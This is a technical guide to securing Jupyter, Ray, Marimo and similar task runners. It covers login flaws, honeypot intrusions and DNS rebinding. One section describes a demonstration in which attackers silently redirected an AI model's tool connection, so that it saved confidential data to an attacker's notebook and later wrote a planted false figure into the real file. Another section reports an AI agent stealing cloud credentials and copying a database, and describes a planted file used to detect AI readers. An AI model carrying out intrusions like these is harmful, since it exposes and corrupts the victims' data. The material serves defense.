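A password change may also fail to remove an intruder. Jupyter signs each login cookie with a secret and accepts any cookie with a valid signature. OSV's *CVE-2026-40934* (2026) reports that Jupyter Server kept this secret in a file and didn't replace it when the password changed, so someone with a stolen cookie could stay logged in after a password reset and a restart. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-40934* rates the flaw as moderate, which seems fair because the attacker must first capture a cookie. The flaw matters most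 after an intrusion, when an administrator may rely on a new password to lock the intruder out. On an old version, deleting "jupyter_cookie_secret" from Jupyter's runtime directory and restarting the server makes it create a new secret.

Opening someone else's notebook is supposed to be safe as long as the user doesn't run it. Jupyter signs the output of notebooks that the current user has run. In any other notebook, it removes dangerous HTML and doesn't run JavaScript. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44727* (2026) describes a flaw in the part of the server that converts notebooks into other formats, such as web pages. A script hidden in a notebook's saved output could run when the server displayed the converted page, take over the user's session and run code in a kernel. Averlon's *CVE-2026-44727* labels the flaw critical but lists a CVSS score of 5.4. Even with that score, the flaw is a concern for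 teams that regularly open notebooks from the internet.

The following versions contain the fixes:

| Package | Flaw | Affected | Fixed in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupyter Server | CVE-2022-29241: token leak | Before 1.17.1 | 1.17.1 | OSV |
| Jupyter Server | CVE-2026-40934: cookies survive a password reset | 2.17.0 and earlier | 2.18.0 | OSV |
| Jupyter Server | CVE-2026-40110: loose matching of permitted sites | 2.17.0 and earlier | 2.18.0 | OSV |
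| Jupyter Server | CVE-2026-35397: access to similarly named folders | Before 2.18.0 | 2.18.0 | OSV |
| Jupyter Server | CVE-2026-44727: script in a converted notebook | Before 2.20 | 2.20 | Averlon |
| jupyter-server-proxy | CVE-2024-28179: no proper login check on WebSockets | Before 3.2.3; 4.x before 4.1.1 | 3.2.3 and 4.1.1 | GCVE |

A team that updated to 2.18.0 for the cookie flaw still needs 2.20. Each Python environment can hold its own copy of Jupyter Server, so the team has to run `pip show jupyter-server` in every environment used to start notebooks. Updating Jupyter Server doesn't update its add-ons, which have their own version numbers. For example, GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Jupyter-Lsp package* (2024) lists unprotected endpoints in jupyter-lsp, a code completion add-on, that could expose files outside Jupyter's root directory to strangers before version 2.2.2.

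### The Jupyter MCP server

A newer add-on, jupyter-mcp-server, lets an AI assistant read, edit and run notebook cells. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting assistants to outside tools. The company Datalayer maintains it, and it has more than 400,000 downloads. Its main endpoint required a token. The developers later added two endpoints that connect the assistant to a different notebook or stop the current one, but these didn't require a token.

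Pluto Security, which sells security software for AI tools, found the omission and reported it in July 2026. The flaw, CVE-2026-77318, allowed anyone who could reach the add-on's port to switch the assistant to a notebook on their own server. In Pluto's demonstration, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read a confidential customer list from the real notebook and wrote a summary. The researchers then switched the connection and asked the assistant to save the summary. The assistant saved it to the attacker's notebook and received a normal message that the save had worked.

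In a second demonstration, they connected the assistant to a copy of the notebook with one figure changed, waited for it to read the figure, and then reconnected it to the original. The assistant then wrote the false figure into the real file. A more careful model probably wouldn't have helped, because nothing in the messages it received showed that the notebook had been swapped.

The two endpoints also did not check which website a request came from. This second flaw, CVE-2026-77359, let a malicious web page send the same requests through a visitor's browser, even when the add-on accepted connections only from the user's own machine.

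Pluto warns that the two flaws together could expose all of a company's internal data. Its demonstrations show only that an attacker can receive what the assistant saves after the switch and feed the assistant false data. They don't show the attacker running code on the victim's machine. Even so, this access is serious because the assistant is meant to work on private notebooks.

Datalayer fixed both flaws in version 1.0.3, five days after the report, by running the checks before any of these added endpoints handles a request. This should also protect endpoints the developers add later. Someone who uses the assistant on one computer can avoid the open port. Datalayer's documentation describes a mode in which the assistant and the add-on communicate through standard input and output instead.

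### What intruders have done with notebooks

Cado Security's *Qubitstrike* describes a 2023 intrusion into one of the company's honeypots, an exposed Jupyter server with fake AWS credentials on it. Someone connected from an IP address in Tunis and opened Jupyter's terminal. Over 195 seconds they checked the processor, tried to become root, listed files, and downloaded and ran a script. Cado concluded from the slow pace that a person was typing the commands.

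The script installed a cryptocurrency miner and added the attacker's SSH key so that they could return. It also searched the disk for credential files, including those for AWS and Google Cloud, and sent the contents to the attacker through Telegram. Cado received an alert when someone opened the fake AWS file, and another shortly afterwards when the attacker tried the credentials.

Running the server under an ordinary account would have blocked the script's steps that needed root, such as installing a rootkit to hide the miner from the list of running programs. It wouldn't have protected any cloud credentials that the account could read, which can be worth far more than the processor time the miner uses. Keeping long-lived cloud keys off a notebook machine therefore matters at least as much as not running as root. The script also tried to copy itself to other machines that the server had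 connected to over SSH.

In 2026 attackers exploited a flaw in Marimo, a newer alternative to Jupyter with a built-in terminal. Marimo required a login for its other WebSocket endpoints but not for the terminal's, so anyone who connected there got a shell. The flaw, CVE-2026-39987, affects versions 0.20.4 and earlier, and version 0.23.0 fixes it. Endor Labs points out that setting an access token did not prevent this access, and that the shell commonly ran as root in default Docker images.

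Marimo's developers published their advisory on the evening of April 8, 2026. The security company Sysdig set up vulnerable honeypots within hours, and Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) records the first attack 9 hours and 41 minutes after publication. The attacker confirmed that they could run commands, disconnected, and then reconnected to look around. About 13 minutes after first connecting, they read a file of fake AWS keys and application secrets. Another 125 IP addresses probed the honeypots in the first 12 hours without using the flaw.

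Nobody had published a working attack at that point. Sysdig takes the speed as a sign that attackers use AI to turn advisories into attacks. That may be true, but this case is weak evidence for it, because the advisory named the endpoint and explained that it lacked a login check, and a competent person could have written the attack from that in an evening. The flaw had no CVE number yet, so a team that relied on CVE alerts would have learned of it too late.

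Other attackers soon exploited the flaw too. *CVE-2026-39987 update* (Clark, 2026) describes a campaign that used it to install botnet software through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to The Hacker News (2026), the malware could run commands for its operator and relay other traffic through the victim's machine. CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog on April 23 (GCVE, *CVE-2026-39987*, 2026) and gave federal agencies until May 7 to fix it.

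On May 10, Sysdig watched an AI agent carry out the later stages of an intrusion through the same flaw. The agent took two cloud credentials from the notebook's machine and used them to fetch an SSH key from AWS Secrets Manager, a service for storing passwords and keys. It used that key to log in to a bastion, a machine that serves as the SSH entrance to a private network. It then copied an entire internal database in under two minutes.

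A human attacker later took the same route and reached the bastion in eight seconds, but that figure covers only the final run of a chain of steps they had already prepared. The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026) reports that the attacker first connected at 12:52. About six hours later, they opened a new connection to the notebook at 18:57:22, obtained an AWS key from the application's stored credentials four seconds later, and logged in to the bastion at 18:57:30. Mascellino (2026), in *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE*, reports that they had spent about four hours writing and debugging their tools and had stored eight scripts on the machine.

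Sysdig had planted a file in the notebook's container that told any AI model reading it to repeat a hidden marker. Every AI-driven attacker that Sysdig had studied exploiting this flaw repeated the marker. This attacker read the file twice and never did, which is one reason Sysdig believes a person was at the keyboard.

No administrator could have responded within the eight seconds, but one might have noticed something during the preparation, when the attacker typed more than 850 commands over nine hours. Sysdig also recommends denying a notebook's cloud credentials permission to read the bastion's SSH key, which works even if nobody notices the attack. This would have prevented both the AI agent in May and the human attacker from taking the key from Secrets Manager with the credentials they found.

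## Securing Ray and other task runners

Ray had no built-in login until November 2025. Anyone who could reach a cluster's ports could run code on it, so operators had to restrict access with a firewall or proxy. Version 2.52.0 added a token much like Jupyter's but left it off by default. A year later, the newest release still turned it on for only some clusters. Whether a Ray cluster is open therefore depends on its version, how it was started, and who can reach it.

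### How one job reaches every machine

Ray's head node runs most of the services an attacker might look for. Its global control service, on port 6379, tracks the cluster, and worker nodes connect to it when they join. The dashboard, a web page for monitoring the cluster, shares its port with the Jobs API, which accepts scripts. Ray Client lets someone use the cluster interactively from a Python session on their laptop. According to Ray's security guide, the dashboard, the Jobs API and Ray Client each give complete access to the cluster and its underlying computing resources.

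A training script that one of the team of four submits spreads through the cluster as follows:

1. The Jobs API receives the command and starts it as a process, by default on the head node.
2. The script asks Ray to run some of its functions elsewhere. A function that runs this way is called a task. The script can also create actors, which are worker processes that keep their data between calls.
3. Ray packs each function and its arguments with cloudpickle, a variant of pickle that can carry a function's code as well as its name.
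4. Ray picks a node with enough free processors or GPUs, and a worker process there unpacks the function and runs it.
5. The result goes into a shared store, where the script can collect it.

A script can reach every machine in the cluster because it can create many tasks and request particular nodes. On each node, its code runs with the rights of the account that started Ray. On a rented cluster, the head node usually also has permission to create machines, which the autoscaler needs, and an intruder may be able to use that permission.

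Ray's developers divide the ways to run code on a cluster into explicit, indirect and implicit execution. Submitting a job or opening a Ray Client session is explicit. Calling the dashboard's web API without Ray's own tools is indirect. Implicit execution comes from the objects that Ray constantly unpacks with cloudpickle, which carry the same risk as any pickle.

This division helps in deciding what to block. Removing Ray's command-line tool from people's laptops closes only one explicit route, because any program that can make a web request can still call the API. Blocking port 8265 stops outsiders from submitting jobs through that API but leaves Ray Client open on port 10001. The implicit route uses the ports through which nodes communicate with each other, so those ports need protection too, even though nobody submits jobs through them. A firewall should let only the cluster's own machines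 reach them.

### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In late 2023, security researchers reported five flaws to Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them but not the fifth, which was that the Jobs API runs code for callers who haven't logged in. MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), the official record of that flaw, includes a severity score of 9.8 and a "disputed" tag, meaning that someone contests the entry and the CVE program has not decided who is right.

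Anyscale argued in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that the report describes neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Ray is designed to run arbitrary code for remote callers, and its security boundary lies outside the cluster, so anyone who can reach the dashboard is already inside that boundary. Anyscale reasoned the same way about a bug it did fix, in which a malformed URL made the dashboard run code. Anyone able to send that URL could already have submitted the same code as a job, so the bug gave them no new abilities.

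Anyscale also said it hadn't added a login because it feared that users would rely on one and neglect network security, leaving them less safe than they believed. But it accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication as an extra layer.

The critics mainly argue that many users don't have the network Anyscale assumes. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, which reported the first known campaign against open clusters, found that templates companies copy to deploy Ray left the dashboard listening on all interfaces. It also says Ray's own Kubernetes guide encouraged people to expose the dashboard. Industry experts Oligo consulted didn't know the dashboard had a Jobs API.

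Oligo also objects to the "disputed" tag because many scanners skip disputed CVEs, so a team could get a clean report on a cluster that was open to the internet. Oligo sells software that watches for attacks on running programs, so it has a commercial reason to stress what scanners miss, but there is good independent evidence for this complaint. Leitschuh (2025), in *Google’s OSV Fix Just Added 500+ New Advisories*, describes how OSV's maintainers confused disputed CVEs with rejected ones and treated them all as withdrawn, which hid this CVE from anyone using OSV's data. When they corrected this in 2025, 500 to 600 advisories appeared.

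The flaw was also missing from CISA's KEV catalog when Leitschuh wrote, even though attackers were exploiting it. CISA lists a flaw only if there is a clear action for organizations to take, and Anyscale had issued no patch. CISA added a later Ray flaw that had a patch, CVE-2025-62593, to the catalog in August 2026.

Some scanners did catch the problem. Tenable's *Ray Dashboard Job RCE (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024) describes a Nessus check, available since April 2024, that tests the dashboard over the network. Tools that read a project's package list and compare version numbers missed the problem.

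Those tools can still miss open clusters, because the version numbers in the databases are misleading. OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023) gives 2.49.2 as the last affected version, but the token didn't exist until 2.52.0 and was off by default for several releases after that. A cluster on Ray 2.55 with no token is as open as one on 2.49, and a tool that relies on this advisory won't report it.

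Leitschuh tried to get Ray's default of disabled token authentication recorded as a flaw. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* gave it the number CVE-2025-34351 and a severity score of 9.3. Six days later, VulnCheck withdrew the CVE at MITRE's request. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says it was withdrawn because the report did not identify a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and because it conflicted with CVE-2023-48022.

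The second reason is sound, since both entries describe a Jobs API that accepts unauthenticated requests. The first is harder to defend, because a vendor could then rule out almost any flaw by writing it into the security model. There is still a case for some such rule. *Shadow, Ghost, and Phantasmawhatever Vulnerabilities* (Jericho, 2026), which criticizes Oligo but doesn't discuss Ray, argues that a CVE for every documented insecure behavior would make the useful entries hard to find. Every router that has an optional unencrypted web page would need one. But Jericho's examples are mostly options that a user has to turn on, whereas Ray's users had to turn on the protection.

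The withdrawal didn't reach every database either. OSV still listed *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default* (2025) in April 2026, with 2.52.0 as the last affected version, so Ray 2.55 also passes a version check against this entry.

Anyscale is right that there is no coding mistake to patch and that a cluster needs an isolated network even if it has a login. Its argument for having no login is weaker. Jupyter also exists to run arbitrary code, yet requires a token by default. The number of compromised clusters suggests that many people skipped the network controls even without a login to give them false confidence. Anyscale itself now favors a default token.

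When a vulnerability is listed as "disputed" with no fixed version, an administrator should test who can reach the service and whether it requires a credential, because updating will not reveal either.

### Which versions require a token

In late November 2026, the newest Ray release on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, was 2.60.1. The default for local clusters, which began with 2.59, was therefore already in effect, while the default for every cluster was still due in 2.61.

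| Ray version | A script starts a local cluster with "ray.init()" | Someone starts a head node with "ray start --head" |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | No token support | No token support |
| 2.52.0 until 2.59 | Off unless the user turns it on | Off unless the user turns it on |
| 2.59 and 2.60 | On; Ray creates a token if there is none | On if Ray finds a token; otherwise the cluster starts open and logs a warning |
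| 2.61 (not yet out) | On; Ray creates a token if there is none | On; the head node won't start without a token |

In early versions of Ray's token authentication, users had to turn it on by setting `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token`. The announcement, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), had said the token would ship as an "opt-out", which suggests it was on from the start. In August 2026, *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) still called it opt-in.

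In current releases, a head node with no token still starts, and the only sign of the problem is a log line that few people read. Worker nodes ignore any token on the machine unless someone has set RAY_AUTH_MODE=token. If the head node finds an old token file, it turns authentication on, and workers without that setting fail to join, even on the same machine. Someone in a hurry might delete the token to get the cluster working, which leaves it open to everyone who can reach it.

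Setting RAY_AUTH_MODE=token on every node avoids both problems. The workers can then join, and a head node without a token stops with an error.

### Setting up a token

The team of four found that a colleague's laptop could list the jobs on their Ray dashboard, which was listening on 0.0.0.0. They can block this access before they set up a token. Saglam advises searching start commands, container images and cluster configurations for "--dashboard-host=0.0.0.0" and removing it where nobody needs it. The dashboard then listens only on the head node, and the team can reach it through an SSH tunnel. This setting doesn't affect ports 6379 and 10001, so the firewall still has to restrict access to those.

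For a cluster whose nodes the team starts by hand, the procedure in Ray's guide for the current releases comes down to five steps:

1. On the head node, run "ray get-auth-token --generate". This writes a token to the file ~/.ray/auth_token, or keeps the existing one if there is a token already.
2. Copy the file to the same place on every worker node and on every computer that will submit jobs, for example with scp, which copies files over SSH. As with Jupyter, the token should not appear in a command.
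3. On each machine, run "chmod 700 ~/.ray" and "chmod 600 ~/.ray/auth_token" so that only the owner can read the file.
4. Set RAY_AUTH_MODE=token on every node and client. Run "ray start --head" on the head node, then "ray start --address=HEAD_IP:6379" on each worker, with the head node's address in place of HEAD_IP.
5. Request the list of jobs without a token, then with a wrong one. The replies should be 401 and 403. Then submit a small job with the right token.

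In current releases, teams that rent machines through Ray's cluster launcher, "ray up", need to edit its configuration file so that it copies the token to each node and adds the RAY_AUTH_MODE setting to .bashrc, a script that runs when a new shell opens. An ordinary "export" command isn't enough because the launcher starts Ray from a different shell. From version 2.61, "ray up" will create the token if necessary and copy it to the head node, which will pass it to the workers, including those the autoscaler adds later.

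Anyscale also provides a script that checks for open ports, described in its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*. The script lists the ports Ray is using on a node, and an outside server then tries to connect to them at the node's public address. An "OK" result can be wrong if a firewall forwards some other external port to Ray. A warning can also be wrong, because the script doesn't check which service responded or whether it asked for a token. Ray's developers advise shutting the cluster down immediately if the warning proves correct.

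This script would not have found the team's problem, because their dashboard was reachable from the office but not from the internet. By default, the script also sends the node's IP address and open ports to Anyscale, though a team can run the server component itself.

### Where Ray looks for the token, and what happens when nodes disagree

Ray uses the first token it finds in this order:

1. The environment variable RAY_AUTH_TOKEN, which contains the token itself.
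2. The environment variable RAY_AUTH_TOKEN_PATH, which gives the location of a token file.
3. The default file, ~/.ray/auth_token.

An old value in RAY_AUTH_TOKEN overrides a correct token file, so the variable is the first thing to check when a new token doesn't work. If RAY_AUTH_TOKEN_PATH points to a missing or empty file, Ray stops instead of trying the default file, according to Ray's *Token Authentication*. Ray's developers recommend files over RAY_AUTH_TOKEN because other programs often read environment variables, and some print them in error reports.

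Ray's guide for 2.61 lists what happens when a node or client joins a cluster with the same or different settings:

| Cluster | Node or client | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token on | Same token | Works |
| Token on | Different token | Cluster rejects it |
| Token on | Token on, but none found | Fails before connecting |
| Token on | Authentication disabled | Cluster rejects it, because it sends no token |
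| Authentication disabled | Token on | Cluster rejects it |
| Authentication disabled | Authentication disabled | Works, with no protection |

The connection fails whenever the two sides' authentication settings don't match. Security engineers call this failing closed, because a mistake stops someone's work but doesn't open the cluster to unauthenticated access. If the two sides instead fell back to a setting they both support, they would connect without authentication, and a single misconfigured worker could remove the protection without anyone noticing.

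In the fifth row, a cluster with authentication off rejects a user who sends a token. The user presumably believes the cluster is checking the token, and the rejection keeps them from continuing to work under that belief. The error is the same as for a missing token, so the user has to check the cluster's settings or the head node's log to learn that authentication is off. As part of this safeguard, several of Ray's web services reject any request with an Authorization header while authentication is off. This can block requests through a reverse proxy that adds such a header for its own login, so the administrator has to make the proxy remove the header or, better, turn on token authentication.

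Failing closed doesn't help in the last row. If every machine has authentication disabled, the settings agree and the cluster is open.

### What the token leaves unprotected

All users and nodes in a Ray cluster share one token, so the cluster can't distinguish between them. The token never expires. When someone leaves the team, the others have to create a new token, copy it to every user and node, and restart the cluster. A job runs under Ray's own account and can normally read the token file on its node, so anyone who has ever been allowed to submit a job may have a copy.

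Plain HTTP sends the token unencrypted in a header of each request. An SSH tunnel, such as the one that "ray dashboard" opens, encrypts the connection between a laptop and the head node. The nodes also send the token to one another, so a cluster on a shared network needs a VPN or TLS between its machines. Ray's developers warn that TLS does not replace an isolated network.

The token also does not isolate one user's jobs from another's. Ray runs any code it receives, whether "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection", according to its security guide. A job can interfere with other jobs and read any files and credentials available to Ray's account. Groups that should not see each other's data need separate clusters.

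The token requirement also doesn't cover the local socket files that some of Ray's processes use to communicate on the same machine. Ray's guide assumes that a machine has only one user or that its users trust each other, which is often untrue of a shared GPU server.

A later release of Ray could also leave some services without the token check. The code that handles calls between Ray's C++ components checks the token in one shared place, so new services there get the check automatically, but Ray's developers have to add it to each web service. This kind of omission caused the flaws in the Jupyter MCP server. No one has reported such a gap in Ray's token code, but after an upgrade it is worth sending the dashboard's services a few requests without a token. Models that the team deploys with Ray Serve need their own test, because the token is meant for controlling the cluster and isn't a login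 for the people who use the models.

Once token authentication is on, monitoring tools also need the token. Setting `RAY_AUTH_SKIP_METRICS=1` makes the metrics readable without a token and keeps the rest protected, which may be reasonable if the metrics contain nothing sensitive and the network is private.

### Ray on Kubernetes

Kubernetes is a system that runs containers across many machines, and KubeRay is the add-on that manages Ray clusters on it. KubeRay makes the shared token much easier to set up. In version 1.6.0 and later, an administrator turns on authOptions in the cluster's description. KubeRay then generates a random token, stores it as a Kubernetes Secret (an object for passwords and keys) and gives it to every Ray container. With older versions, the administrator creates the Secret by hand.

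Ray's guide includes a good test of token authentication. The administrator submits a one-line job without a token and should get a 401 error. With the token, the same job runs and prints the resources of three nodes. Anyone who can read Secrets in that Kubernetes namespace can also get the token, so the administrator has to restrict that permission too.

Ray still treats everyone who uses the shared token as one user. From version 2.55, Ray can instead use Kubernetes' role-based access control, in which an administrator grants each person specific permissions. When a request arrives, Ray sends the caller's credential to Kubernetes to identify the caller, then checks with Kubernetes whether that person has the "ray:write" permission on that cluster. People can use their existing accounts, including company or cloud accounts if the administrator has connected them to Kubernetes.

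This fixes the worst problem with the shared token, because the administrator can remove one person by deleting the rule that grants them access, without issuing new credentials to everyone else. The change can take up to five minutes to take effect because Ray caches recently approved credentials. That delay matters after an intrusion, so the administrator should also block the intruder's network access and stop any jobs they started.

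The "ray:write" permission covers everything a user might do on the cluster, including running any code. Users' jobs are no better isolated from each other than before. The jobs also run in containers that hold a credential for the cluster itself, so someone about to lose access could probably copy that credential and use it until it expires.

Ray's documentation gives two names for the variable that enables this option, RAY_ENABLE_K8S_TOKEN_AUTH and ENABLE_K8S_TOKEN_AUTH. If KubeRay sets it through authOptions, users don't have to choose between them.

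The shared token and a private network are enough for the team of four if its members all trust each other. An organization that already runs Kubernetes and has people joining and leaving should use the role-based option.

### Dask, Spark and PyTorch

Other task runners make similar assumptions about the network, and they differ mainly in what an operator can turn on.

| Task runner | Who can run code by default | What the operator can turn on |
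|---|---|---|
| Ray 2.60, started with "ray start --head" | Anyone who can reach it, unless Ray finds a token | A shared token or Kubernetes permissions |
| Dask | Anyone who can reach the scheduler or a worker | TLS certificates for clients, scheduler and workers |
| Spark's standalone cluster | Anyone who can reach the master | A shared secret |
| PyTorch distributed | Anyone who can reach the training processes | No authorization; only the network protects it |

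Dask, like Ray, spreads Python code over many machines. Its scheduler takes work from clients on port 8786 and passes it to workers. According to its documentation, Dask lets people run arbitrary code remotely, and workers should run only on trusted networks. By default, Dask doesn't require credentials. An operator can require TLS certificates from every client, worker and scheduler, which also encrypts the traffic. This gives stronger protection than Ray's token alone but takes more work to set up.

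Dask had a flaw, CVE-2021-42343, that is useful to compare with the Ray dispute. When someone started Dask on a single machine, its workers were supposed to accept connections only from that machine. Before version 2021.10.0 of Dask's "distributed" package, they listened on external interfaces, usually on a random high port, and a stranger who found the port could run code. Dask's developers fixed the flaw in that version.

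The Dask flaw had the same result for a victim as an open Ray dashboard. But Dask's developers had intended the workers to be private, so everyone could agree that the exposure was a bug, and scanners could check for a fixed version. Whether a flaw gets a clear entry in vulnerability databases can depend more on what the developers intended than on how dangerous it is.

Spark, an older system for processing large datasets, leaves authentication off by default, according to its security documentation. Turning on "spark.authenticate" makes Spark's components prove to each other that they know a shared secret. In standalone mode, which uses Spark's own simple cluster manager, everyone uses the same secret, so one user can impersonate another. On Kubernetes, or on Hadoop's cluster manager YARN, Spark generates a different secret for each application, which limits the damage if one leaks.

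For several years, Spark's master also accepted programs through a web-based interface on port 6066 that didn't require the secret (CVE-2018-11770). Spark 2.4 and later turn this interface off by default, but administrators of older clusters should check whether it is still on.

When teams run Ray inside Spark, Ray's head node runs on the machine that controls the Spark application, and its workers run inside Spark tasks. Spark's secret and Ray's token are separate. Ray's set-up functions neither create the token nor copy it to the Spark machines, so the administrator has to do both first. From Ray 2.61, the set-up will fail after about two minutes if the token is missing on the workers.

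PyTorch's distributed features have no job submission service, so an operator starts a training process on each machine. The processes find each other through an agreed address and port, then exchange data and sometimes instructions. PyTorch's security policy warns that anyone with access to the network can run code with the rights of the user who started the training. The features have no token authentication to turn on, and choosing a private address isn't enough, as the vLLM flaw described earlier showed. The firewall has to block access to these ports from all machines except those taking part in the training.

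Ray's training library starts PyTorch's distributed processes on the worker nodes, and those processes open their own connections, which Ray's authentication token doesn't cover. A team that has set up the token correctly still needs a firewall around the nodes during training runs.

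## Protecting services that listen only on the developer's own machine

Many developers also run Ray or Jupyter on their own laptops, where the service usually listens on 127.0.0.1 and other machines can't connect to it. Corgea, a company that sells code-scanning tools, points out that this keeps out only clients that connect directly over the network. A hostile web page can still send requests to the service through the developer's browser, which runs the page's scripts.

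### What browsers let one site do to another

Browsers limit this with the same-origin policy, which normally stops a script in one origin from reading replies from another. An origin is the combination of a scheme (http or https), a host name and a port. Jupyter at http://localhost:8888 and Ray at http://localhost:8265 have different origins because their ports differ.

The policy does less to stop a script from sending requests. Any page can submit a simple form to another site, and although the page can't read the reply, the request may already have changed something. This is called cross-site request forgery (CSRF), and it was one of the two flaws in the Jupyter MCP server. Before sending a less common request, such as one that deletes something or sets certain headers, the browser checks whether the receiving service allows such requests from that origin. It sends the request only if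 the service does.

### How DNS rebinding gets around the policy

The browser identifies an origin by its host name but connects to a numeric address, which it looks up through the domain name system (DNS). A domain's owner can change that address at any time without changing the origin, and DNS rebinding exploits this.

Suppose someone on the team of four is testing a training script on a laptop, with Ray's dashboard on 127.0.0.1:8265, and opens a website that carries a malicious ad.

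1. The ad loads a page from attacker.example on port 8265. The port has to match Ray's because it is part of the origin.
2. The attacker changes the address of attacker.example to 127.0.0.1. The first DNS answer was valid for only a short time, so the browser soon has to look the name up again.
3. The page's script sends another request to attacker.example. The browser looks up the name, gets 127.0.0.1 and connects to Ray on the laptop.
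4. The scheme, name and port are the same as before, so the browser treats Ray as part of the attacker's site and sends the request without asking Ray for permission.
5. Ray replies, and the script can read the reply.

A private browser window doesn't protect against DNS rebinding, because the attack doesn't use the victim's cookies. The attack may take a few tries. Leitschuh, who demonstrated it against Ray, got it to work on Macs on several home networks around Seattle, according to OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025). Some corporate networks likely block DNS rebinding, but probably not many, according to the same advisory.

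In step 2 the attacker can also choose a private address on the office network, and the browser will connect to that machine instead. A web page that an employee opens can then reach a Ray cluster behind the company firewall. This weakens the assumption that a private network contains only trusted callers.

### Why Ray's check for "Mozilla" failed

Before version 2.52.0, Ray tried to recognize browsers and refuse their requests to submit jobs. Programs usually identify themselves in the User-Agent header, which begins with "Mozilla" in all common browsers. Ray rejected requests with such a header if they used POST or PUT, the methods for submitting or changing something. In a code comment, a developer called the check "very weak" but believed that a script in a web page couldn't change the header.

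The specification for how scripts send requests does allow them to change it. Firefox and Safari follow the specification, but Chrome has a bug that prevents the change, which protected its users from this attack.

In an ordinary cross-site request, Ray's check for "Mozilla" in the User-Agent header blocked the script. If the script changed the header, the browser first requested Ray's permission to send the request, which Ray didn't give. After DNS rebinding, the browser no longer requested permission, so the script could change the header and submit a job that ran under the developer's own account.

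GitHub gives this flaw, CVE-2025-62593, a CVSS score of 9.4, and NVD's *CVE-2025-62593 Detail* gives no separate score. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates it "Important" instead of "Critical" because the victim has to visit a malicious site and the attacker has to carry out DNS rebinding. Red Hat's rating seems closer to the risk for any one developer, who is exposed only when running an old version of Ray while using Firefox or Safari. But a successful attacker gains complete control of Ray, so the lower rating is no reason to delay the update.

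### What 2.52.0 changed, and what later versions added

The fix in Ray 2.52.0 keeps the old check and adds a second one for detecting browsers. Modern browsers attach headers whose names begin with "Sec-Fetch" to describe how a page made a request, and scripts can't alter them. A change by richo-anyscale (2025), one of Ray's developers, made Ray refuse job submissions that carry any of these headers, even if the User-Agent looks harmless.

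This is better than the old check alone, but it may not have stopped the attack completely. According to http.dev's *Sec-Fetch-Mode*, browsers send that header only to addresses they treat as trustworthy, which means HTTPS sites and localhost. During DNS rebinding, the browser treats the server as an unencrypted site at attacker.example, so it would probably leave the header out. If so, 2.52.0 could still have accepted the attacker's job. This is deduced from how browsers are supposed to behave and should be tested before anyone relies on it, but it is a good reason not to stop at 2.52.0. Older browsers are another gap, since Safari began sending these headers only in March 2023, according to Web Platform DX's *Fetch metadata request headers*.

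Ray's developers soon extended the check:

| Ray version | Protection against browsers |
|---|---|
| 2.51.2 | Received improved browser checks, but has no token support |
| 2.52.0 | Refuses job submissions with Sec-Fetch headers; adds the optional token |
| 2.52.1 | Tests for more headers that only browsers send |
| 2.54.0 | Also refuses requests from browsers to delete things |

The release notes in ecosyste.ms' *Build* (2025) describe the change in Ray 2.52.1 as "more robust handling" of the same CVE. The entry for 2.51.2 comes from Morph's copy of Ray's release history. OSV still lists 2.51.2 as affected, so a scanner will report it.

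The change in 2.54.0 fixed a separate flaw, CVE-2026-27482. Ray had been blocking POST and PUT requests from browsers but not DELETE requests. A web page could therefore use DNS rebinding to delete jobs or shut down Ray Serve, as GitHub's *Ray dashboard DELETE endpoints allow unauthenticated browser-triggered DoS* (2026) explains, but not to run code.

Ray can't refuse all browser requests, because people view the dashboard in a browser. Recognizing browsers limits what an attacker can change, but on a cluster without a token, a page that has rebound its domain can probably still read what the dashboard displays, such as the list of jobs and their logs.

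### What is known about real attacks

CISA added CVE-2025-62593 to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog on August 17, 2026, and gave federal agencies until August 20 to fix it. Saglam explains that a CISA directive allows this three-day deadline for flaws the agency considers especially risky. CISA's earlier assessment, made in November 2025 and included in MITRE's CVE record, *Ray is vulnerable to RCE via Safari & Firefox Browsers* (2025), listed only a proof of concept and rated the attack as not automatable.

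CISA has not said publicly what changed its assessment. According to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*, the agency doesn't release details of exploitation and lists the flaw's use in ransomware as "unknown". Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-62593* records that VulnCheck also lists the flaw as exploited, again without describing an attack.

The most detailed public evidence concerns RondoDox, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control) that overloads websites with traffic and mines cryptocurrency. Godinho's *RondoDox Botnet* reports that honeypots run by the security company Bitsight recorded it trying 174 different exploits between May 2025 and February 2026. It first tried to exploit this Ray flaw on November 24, 2025, two days before the CVE was published. Godinho attributes the early attempt to a demonstration of the attack that was already public. The fix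 had also been in Ray's public code since November 14.

But the botnet's operators sent a User-Agent header that began with "Mozilla" and contained an email address of their own. Even an old version of Ray would have rejected the request because of the "Mozilla" prefix. Godinho found similar errors in their other exploits.

RondoDox also sent these requests directly from its own servers rather than through a browser, so they are poor evidence about attacks on laptops. An old Ray server that is open to the internet accepts jobs from anyone, so a botnet that finds one doesn't need DNS rebinding. A honeypot of this kind also doesn't browse the web, so it would never record an attack that goes through a developer's browser.

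Public evidence therefore shows that attackers were interested in the flaw, but not that anyone has successfully used it through a browser. CISA may know more. Saglam, who works for Ray's maintainer and has little reason to exaggerate the problem, calls the listing accurate.

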